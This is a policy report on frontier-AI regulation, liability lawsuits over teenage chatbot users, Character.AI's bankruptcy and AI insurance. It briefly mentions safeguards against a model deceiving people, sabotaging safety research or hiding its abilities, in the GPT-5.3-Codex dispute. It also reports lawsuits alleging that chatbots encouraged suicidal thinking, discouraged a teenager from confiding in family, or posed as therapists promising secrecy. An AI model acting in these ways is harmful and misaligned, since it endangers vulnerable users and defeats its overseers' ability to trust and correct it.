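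New York added some duties of its own. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

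New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may matter more than any of these duties. The department also supervises banks and insurers, and the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject. If the office enforced that requirement, it could demand more than California does.

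The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, closely follows the other two laws but restores the audits that California had dropped. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

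The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This goes beyond the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026, because a company cannot withdraw from the annual audit. But the company still chooses the auditor and makes the redactions, which also limit what the state can see. The audit also checks compliance with a framework without testing whether following it would make anyone safe.

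### The European Union and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act words these duties broadly, which leaves room for a more detailed Code of Practice.

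Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired one of the working groups. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show the Commission that it meets the act's requirements in another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

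That chapter codifies much of what researchers had proposed and some developers had practised. A signatory must write a framework with risk thresholds, test each model against them and give the Commission a report before putting the model on the market. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The American laws require developers only to disclose how far such evaluators were involved.

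The code's deadlines for reporting incidents were new. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of model weights is a reportable breach even if nobody is hurt. Zhu notes that signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

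The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers make the European duties the most verifiable of those that address catastrophic risk, but mainly for the regulator. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to reduce systemic risk. The public has a stronger right to read companies' frameworks in California, but few officials there have the power to investigate beyond what is published.

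### China's filing, security assessment and labels

China's AI regulation first addressed different risks. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which seven agencies issued in 2023, make providers responsible for what their services produce. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not endanger national security, discriminate or spread false information. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration.

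In practice, China's filing requirement for generative AI services works more like licensing than paperwork. The company submits its own assessment, test questions and other material to the provincial office, officials try out the model, and the Cyberspace Administration of China makes the final decision. By its own count, 346 services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024, since adopted as a national standard, sets pass marks for AI models. It lists 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to violations of privacy. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from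 passing with a model that avoids every political question.

No American or European rule for frontier models is as precise as the Chinese test. But a model could pass the test and still be able to carry out a cyberattack, because most of the 31 risks concern content. The Interim Measures also exempt research and in-house use that does not serve the public in China, while California asks for regular assessments of such use.

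Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Some labels must be visible or audible, and others are in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, before companies elsewhere promised the White House that July that they would develop ways of marking AI content. The 2025 rule therefore extended a state requirement instead of codifying a voluntary commitment.

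### Which duties were new

| Law | Existing practice made compulsory | New duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework; publish risk assessments with each model | Obey the framework; justify changes; report incidents and internal risks; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Report incidents sooner; file a statement and pay fees; follow any rules the new office writes |
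| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Undergo an annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act and Code | Test for dangerous capabilities; use outside evaluators; keep a framework | Notify the Commission; summarise training data; report incidents; submit to inspection |
| China's rules | Little voluntary practice; mostly extensions of earlier controls on online platforms | File before launch; pass a security assessment; label AI content |

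American lawmakers required what leading developers were already doing, and twice abandoned a rule that could have stopped a release, in SB 1047 and in the first version of the RAISE Act. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because there was no agreed way to measure unreasonable risk and an unclear ban could have punished careful companies. But government authority has therefore reinforced disclosure, a norm that was already spreading, far more than restraint.

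China would be nearest the state corner of Clark's triangle. Officials set the standard, judge whether a service meets it and can keep the service off the market, which is close to van Vught's state control model. But companies and universities take part in the committee that writes technical standards, so professional authority has some influence. The placement is less certain for catastrophic risk, where China has relied more on guidance and voluntary pledges, such as the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

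The EU's approach falls between state and professional norm-setting. Experts drafted the code, the Commission can enforce the law behind it, and access to a large market gives companies a further reason to comply. Where exactly the EU falls depends on whether the Commission uses the powers it gained only in August 2026 to supervise companies' own methods or to begin prescribing them.

The three American states are hardest to place on the triangle, because it has no corner for the company leaders who write the rules. In accreditation, academics set the standards and the federal government tied funding to them. Under SB 53, each company's leaders use their managerial authority to set its standard, and the state enforces that standard with penalties. No single position would fit the whole country either, since federal officials withdrew Claude Mythos 5 by letter while California was asking developers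 to publish their own plans.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. If this is true, OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

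Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card and believed the model lacked such autonomy.

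The Midas Project reads the wording to mean that a high cyber rating is enough to trigger the safeguards, while OpenAI says that the model must also be autonomous and that OpenAI decides whether it is. The company admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable model had already topped public tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

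At the time of the complaint, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face.

Whichever reading is right, the case shows a weakness in SB 53. The law penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but it sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet. A promise not to release a model until it passes a named test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise, and the developers that make the most specific promises face the greatest risk of a penalty.

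A company can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the modified version. It could in principle relax a rule and release a model under the new version before outsiders had read it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than that companies write a voluntary safety plan and be honest about it, while leaving them free to change the plan. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 fits that description. SB 53 was already in force and required the company to publish and justify the change, which Anthropic did at length.

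It may be unclear which document the law applies to. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose terms on revision closely follow SB 53. Zhu found that the framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that the three earlier texts are no longer on the company's portal. Readers therefore cannot check the changes Anthropic reports against the original texts.

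Still, a year earlier, critics could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. In 2026 it had to defend its compliance with a law, and an official had the power to take it to court. The possible penalty is small for OpenAI, but a finding that it had broken a safety law could damage it in other ways.

### Revisions before and after SB 53

Companies' accounts of their revisions did not improve after the duty to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Zhu's strict measure, which counts vaguely announced changes as silent. Before that date, 60 per cent of material changes were silent (92 of 153), compared with 67 per cent afterwards (160 of 239).

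This is too little evidence to show that the law failed, and Zhu makes no causal claim. Even if each change were independent, the margin of error on the seven-point difference would be about ten points. But the changes come from only three revisions before the law and five after it, mostly by different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell.

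A simpler reason to expect little improvement is that a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it revised. It could meet the European code's requirement to say "how and why" in a similar way. If the law required the full list of changes that Zhu recommends, an auditor in Illinois could compare a company's conduct with its earlier promises as well as its latest ones.

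### Protection for whistleblowers

Because much of the evidence stays inside companies, SB 53 relies on employees to report it. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

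The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor would fall outside that definition, and so might an engineer who trains models and happens to see a colleague hide a bad test result. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of the law, so the gap is widest for dangers that are legal. This is serious because the law does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model.

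Illinois copied the narrow definition but added its emergency management agency to the bodies that employees can report to. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already protects employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their job has nothing to do with risk.

### Delayed releases in Europe

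Opponents of AI regulation often warn that companies will keep their best models out of places with strict laws. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, tested this on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that 11 per cent of the models reached the EU late or never, compared with 7 per cent in the UK.

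The researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Google's chatbot Bard, for instance, reached the EU months late in 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. The British figure is consistent with the researchers' explanation, since the UK also had delays and kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has no equivalent of the AI Act.

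The AI Act has not yet had a fair test, however. Its duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight-year study period, and the Commission could not fine anyone until after the period ended. The study also counts delays without showing whether they did any good. Delaying a model to fix a privacy problem, for example, serves the law's purpose. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should weigh the risk of delaying people's access to the latest models. The EU was then considering a "Digital Omnibus" to make its data rules easier for AI developers to follow.

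These delays are some of the clearest evidence that a law can change what frontier developers do. The companies released the same models elsewhere immediately, so neither rivalry nor professional opinion explains the difference. The law responsible was a data protection law that predated ChatGPT by years and was backed by an established regulator and large fines.

### How durable the laws are

The EU has kept its timetable for general-purpose models but wavered on other parts of the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had also missed a deadline for guidance on which systems those rules cover. The Commission's powers over frontier models began on schedule in August, and it has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

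In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to preempt it.

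The threats did not stop the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, according to the date IAPP gives. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois went ahead in July despite strong federal opposition. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's sponsor, had dismissed Trump's threat, Fortune (2026) reported. In August the accounting firm KPMG still thought it unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three laws. California was still implementing SB 53 in November.

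Developers' lobbying has also changed direction. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long battle. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, now endorses the three states' shared approach as a basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company with customers everywhere gains from one set of rules, particularly if they mostly require documents it already writes. In return, developers might hope for protection from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill introduced in February 2026, would shield them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

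Because the three state laws are similar, developers would still face much the same requirements if a court struck down one of them, although the same legal argument might then succeed against the others. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the states coordinated the laws on purpose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and argues that a consensus is forming around published frameworks, even as the federal government opposes state regulation.

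Congress could replace all three state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act, which the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes as building on the states' framework at national level. A federal law could make the states' common duties more durable, since developers could no longer escape them by defeating a few state laws. It could also lock in only the duties that all three states share, which do not include audits. Under the Illinois law, a company can follow federal rules instead only if those rules also require independent audits, but that condition would no longer apply if Congress overrode the state law altogether.

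## Lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users

Character.AI and OpenAI each announced new protections for young users within about a day of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. No law on companion chatbots required those protections at the time, so this is the clearest case of commercial pressure changing an AI product. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, so the case also shows what can happen to such protections when the company behind them fails.

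Character.AI runs an app where people create and talk to chatbot characters. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. It was no longer competing at the frontier by 2026, but it faced lawsuits over harm to young users almost a year before OpenAI did.

### The lawsuits and the changes that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company promptly announced changes to its models for under-18s and a reminder for users who had chatted for an hour. It said it had already added a pop-up directing people who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line.

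Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December, and within days the company described a separate model for teenagers. A model takes longer than that to build, so the Texas suits can explain at most the timing of the announcement.

Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, a federal judge declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The ruling did not find that the app had caused Setzer's death, which Garcia would still have to prove. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company asked to appeal immediately, saying its users had a right to receive information from generative AI.

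In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and promising parental controls, which it launched a month later. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if OpenAI detected signs of acute distress. In its formal reply to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

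| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI changes its models for minors and adds time reminders |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI; Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | No major new event | Character.AI offers parents weekly activity reports |
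| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | None |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; more families sue Character.AI | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
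| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Kentucky sues Character.AI | OpenAI starts estimating ChatGPT users' ages |

### What came first

Litigation is the best explanation for the earliest changes. Character.AI acted in October 2024, two months before the Texas investigation and more than a year before California's law. But newspapers reported Garcia's suit as soon as she filed it, so the dates don't show whether fear of damages or fear of bad publicity prompted the changes. The two also reinforce each other, because a complaint gives journalists a detailed story and documents to quote. OpenAI said in its August post that it had meant to explain its plans later, but recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had persuaded it to do so sooner. This is good evidence that the cases affected its timing, though OpenAI did not say the lawsuit had.

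Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, which came a year after Garcia sued, is harder to attribute. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited minors to two hours a day, then removed their access by 25 November 2025, and introduced a new system for checking ages. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, although a defendant has reason not to credit the people suing it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentioned both growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.

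New laws were a realistic prospect by then. Two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, Governor Newsom had signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. The day before the announcement, U.S. senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Lawsuits probably prompted the company's first, limited fixes, and more lawsuits and the prospect of regulation probably led to its own ban.

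Users did not ask Character.AI to stop teenagers from talking to its chatbots. Tom Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* described the teenagers' unhappiness, and 404 Media reported that users also objected to the app's new filters and age verification. If Character.AI had listened only to its most active customers, it would have loosened its restrictions instead.

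In August 2025 Character.AI hired a bank to find a buyer or new financing, and the bank approached about 28 parties. According to a banker's declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), they consistently replied that the product impressed them but that "the litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. Lawsuits can thus hurt a company long before a verdict by making it hard to sell or finance, though the declaration does not show whether Character.AI heard these replies before it announced the ban.

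The states sent letters before they sued. Kentucky filed the first chatbot harm case by a state in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026), and Pennsylvania followed in May over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. These suits came too late to explain Character.AI's ban, but they could still affect whether the company kept to it. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the ban was incomplete.

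### When a safeguard pays for itself

A company that thinks only about money will add a safeguard if

*n* × *q* × *D* > *C*

Here *n* is the number of serious injuries the safeguard would prevent in a year, *q* is the chance that an injury leads to a payment, *D* is the average payment including legal costs, and *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including lost customers.

Suppose that age checks would cost a chatbot company $6 million a year and prevent four serious injuries. If one injury in four leads to a payment and the average payment is $10 million, the checks save the company 4 × ¼ × $10 million = $10 million, which is more than they cost. If the average payment falls to $4 million, they save only $4 million and the company is better off financially without them, even though they would still prevent four injuries.

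A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour without a verdict. Garcia's suit raised *q* for every chatbot company by showing that a bereaved parent could find lawyers and a legal theory, and the ruling of May 2025 raised it again. Federal rules of evidence also reduce the legal risk of fixing a fault, because they generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

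The same calculation fails for a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a developer worth $20 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth it for society, since it prevents expected damage of 0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so the safeguard saves it only 0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million a year, and it would decline to spend the $100 million. This would be true even if courts always awarded full damages. Insurance could help only if a policy covered far more than the developer was worth.

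Liability is much better suited to injuries to individual users. These injuries happen often enough for companies to learn from the first few cases, each has an identifiable victim, and most companies can pay for them. Plaintiffs can also sue a richer defendant. Garcia sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and Google joined the settlement.

Lawsuits can also bring evidence to light. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant records, a family can obtain internal messages and test results that a company would never publish. Outsiders often do not see these records, because courts let parties keep much of the material confidential and most cases settle. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled with the families in 2026 for an undisclosed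 amount. Garcia's case ended in October, so no jury will decide whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, and the public will not get a full account of what the company knew.

Liability norms come from both private parties and the state, since a parent decides whether to sue and legislators and judges decide what counts as a wrong. SB 243 strengthened this combination by letting people harmed by a violation sue the company themselves.

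### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business in the filings as unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company took in $5.3 million in August 2026 and had an operating loss of $8–9 million a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

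Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property, and hired 66 of the company's 86 staff. That left 18 people to run the app, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. Filters and age checks need constant maintenance, so the loss of staff alone put these protections at risk.

The app itself went to auction, and the winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November whose name seems to mock the chatbots' stock phrases. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7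 and 8 December.

Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on 16 November, when its bid was $10 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Character.AI's promises in that contract about privacy consents and age checks expired once the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for afterwards. After the auction, Character.AI said in a press statement that the buyer was committed to maintaining its standards. That is much weaker than a contractual duty, though the court could still approve stricter terms. California's SB 243 binds any owner that serves Californians, so the crisis procedure and the reminders should survive there. The law does not require a ban on open-ended chats for minors, and a new owner that needs revenue will have a reason to reconsider the ban.

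The sale originally included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). In some of the chats, users discussed suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected, partly because the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. The company then said that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. The order of events suggests that the states won this concession.

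The concession has gaps. A child who gave a false age, or someone who wrote their messages at 15 and has since turned 18, may count as an adult. Character.AI also trained its models on users' conversations, and deleting a conversation does not remove what a model learned from it. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Jones cites a 2022 precedent in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data from children under 13.

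Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The November contract also required a court order protecting the buyer from liability for users' past conversations. People with claims would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company. Kentucky and Pennsylvania appear among its 20 largest unsecured creditors. The company maintains that its 163 million current and past users are not creditors, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026).

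Selling assets free of old claims usually raises the price, which benefits creditors, including injured people. But it also lets the buyer run the same app with the same models without liability for harm they may already have done. The buyer would be liable for new injuries, so it would still have an incentive to prevent them if it has enough money to lose.

### Testing age checks and crisis responses

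A ban on chats for under-18s is specific enough that violations can be identified. Anyone can check whether the app turns away a user who admits to being 15, but it is much harder to find out how often the app mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. Garcia called the company's solution "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", in an email quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A proper test of the app's age checks would need a large group of people whose real ages the testers knew, and ideally the company's cooperation.

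Most independent checks have been smaller. Futurism journalists found Character.AI chatbots dedicated to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders that were accessible to minors, at a time when the company described its platform as safe for users aged 13 and over. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, found a character posing as a therapist that promised to keep everything a user wrote private. Shortly after OpenAI launched its parental controls, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Checks like these can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails or whether it has improved.

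Crisis responses are easier to test, because a researcher can put the same question to a chatbot repeatedly. In a study published on the day Raine's parents sued, researchers led by RAND's Ryan McBain asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but their responses to questions of intermediate risk did not follow the clinicians' ratings. The study used single questions, however, while the lawsuits concern conversations that went on for weeks or months. OpenAI had said its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

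OpenAI has better evidence about real conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave far fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. OpenAI consulted clinicians, but it chose the test cases and the standard for a good answer. Outsiders can't check the estimate because the chats are private.

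Character.AI's records may never become public either. The attorneys general complained that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court.

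## Insurers, private regulators and investors

People who are about to risk money, such as the bidders for Character.AI, can insist on evidence first. Insurers and shareholders could use the same leverage on frontier developers. So could private companies that sell regulation under a government licence, though these have only been proposed for frontier AI. So far investors have obtained more from a frontier developer than insurers have, but only information about risks, with no promise to reduce them.

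### How an insurer could change a developer's conduct

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer prevents enough harm to outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

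An insurer can charge a careless client more, exclude a risk from the policy, or refuse cover until the client takes a precaution. Many cyber insurers, for instance, require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity when someone logs in. Insurers can also inspect their clients, as American Nuclear Insurers does when it sends its own nuclear engineers into power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. Car insurers crash-tested cars long before the US road safety agency did, and later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

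But an insurer saves just as much money by helping a client avoid blame. Research that Trout cites found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information after a breach, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

Under Trout's test, insurance will reduce harm if something is making companies less careful than they should be and the insurer has the means and the motive to correct it. The second condition is easier to meet with a few large clients than with thousands of small ones, and with a specialist insurer than with a general one. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. The policy should also be large enough that the insurer can't afford to learn from its losses.

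Insurers' incentives also depend on liability law. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it can reduce its liability only by causing less harm. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the usual practice in its industry. A single insurer that covered the whole industry would then have a reason to keep that practice undemanding.

Trout thinks frontier AI easily passes the first step for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Developers are racing one another, their founders tend to be optimists, and any safety research one developer paid for would also benefit its rivals. Small product failures are different, because customers already punish developers for them.

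Part of this argument is out of date. Trout took $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company, and thought in 2025 that a claim of that size could bankrupt the smaller developers, with Anthropic a possible exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could pay such a claim itself, so the case for insuring it rests more on competition and overconfidence than on any inability to pay, at least for disasters that insurers would agree to cover.

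### What insurers cover and exclude

At the end of 2025, very few insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI problems seen until then, such as false answers and copyright claims, because the wording did not exclude them. Courts usually read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so insurers had begun to add exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared an exclusion for generative AI.

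Some insurers, by contrast, were starting to cover AI risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower.

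Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they also cap the payment for any single claim. These exclusions apply to several of the disasters that developers wrote their safety frameworks to prevent.

Insurers normally enter a new market by selling small policies and using the claims to work out what to charge. They can't do this with a disaster that may happen only once. Terrorism cover became hard to afford after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody would insure the first nuclear power plants, so governments had to step in both times.

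Trout proposes that they do so again, with a compulsory policy for the few developers at the frontier. It would cover named catastrophes up to at least $2 billion, without the usual exclusions. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, as Google and Microsoft otherwise would. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they did not.

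At an annual premium of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A frontier developer could afford that. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's share prospectus. Trout warns against the politically easier choice, a broad requirement for perhaps $100 million of cover that allows exclusions and captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover). Insurers would then exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves, so little would change.

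Even the better version would do more for safety than for public knowledge. An insurer's engineers could see records that outsiders can't, but the proposal doesn't require them to publish what they find. The public might learn only that a developer was insured. If the premium became known, it would be informative, though less so than premiums for cars or houses. Trout concludes from past cases that insurers price dangers fairly well once they have thought of them, but do badly with dangers that nobody foresaw.

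### What business customers ask for

Large companies already make developers buy some insurance, and Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to them. This requirement is enforceable by contract, but it guarantees that somebody can pay a claim and provides little information about the model.

The terms that developers offer business customers also tend to protect the buyer rather than people outside the contract. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, and Anthropic did the same from January 2024. Developers also commonly agree not to train models on a business customer's data by default.

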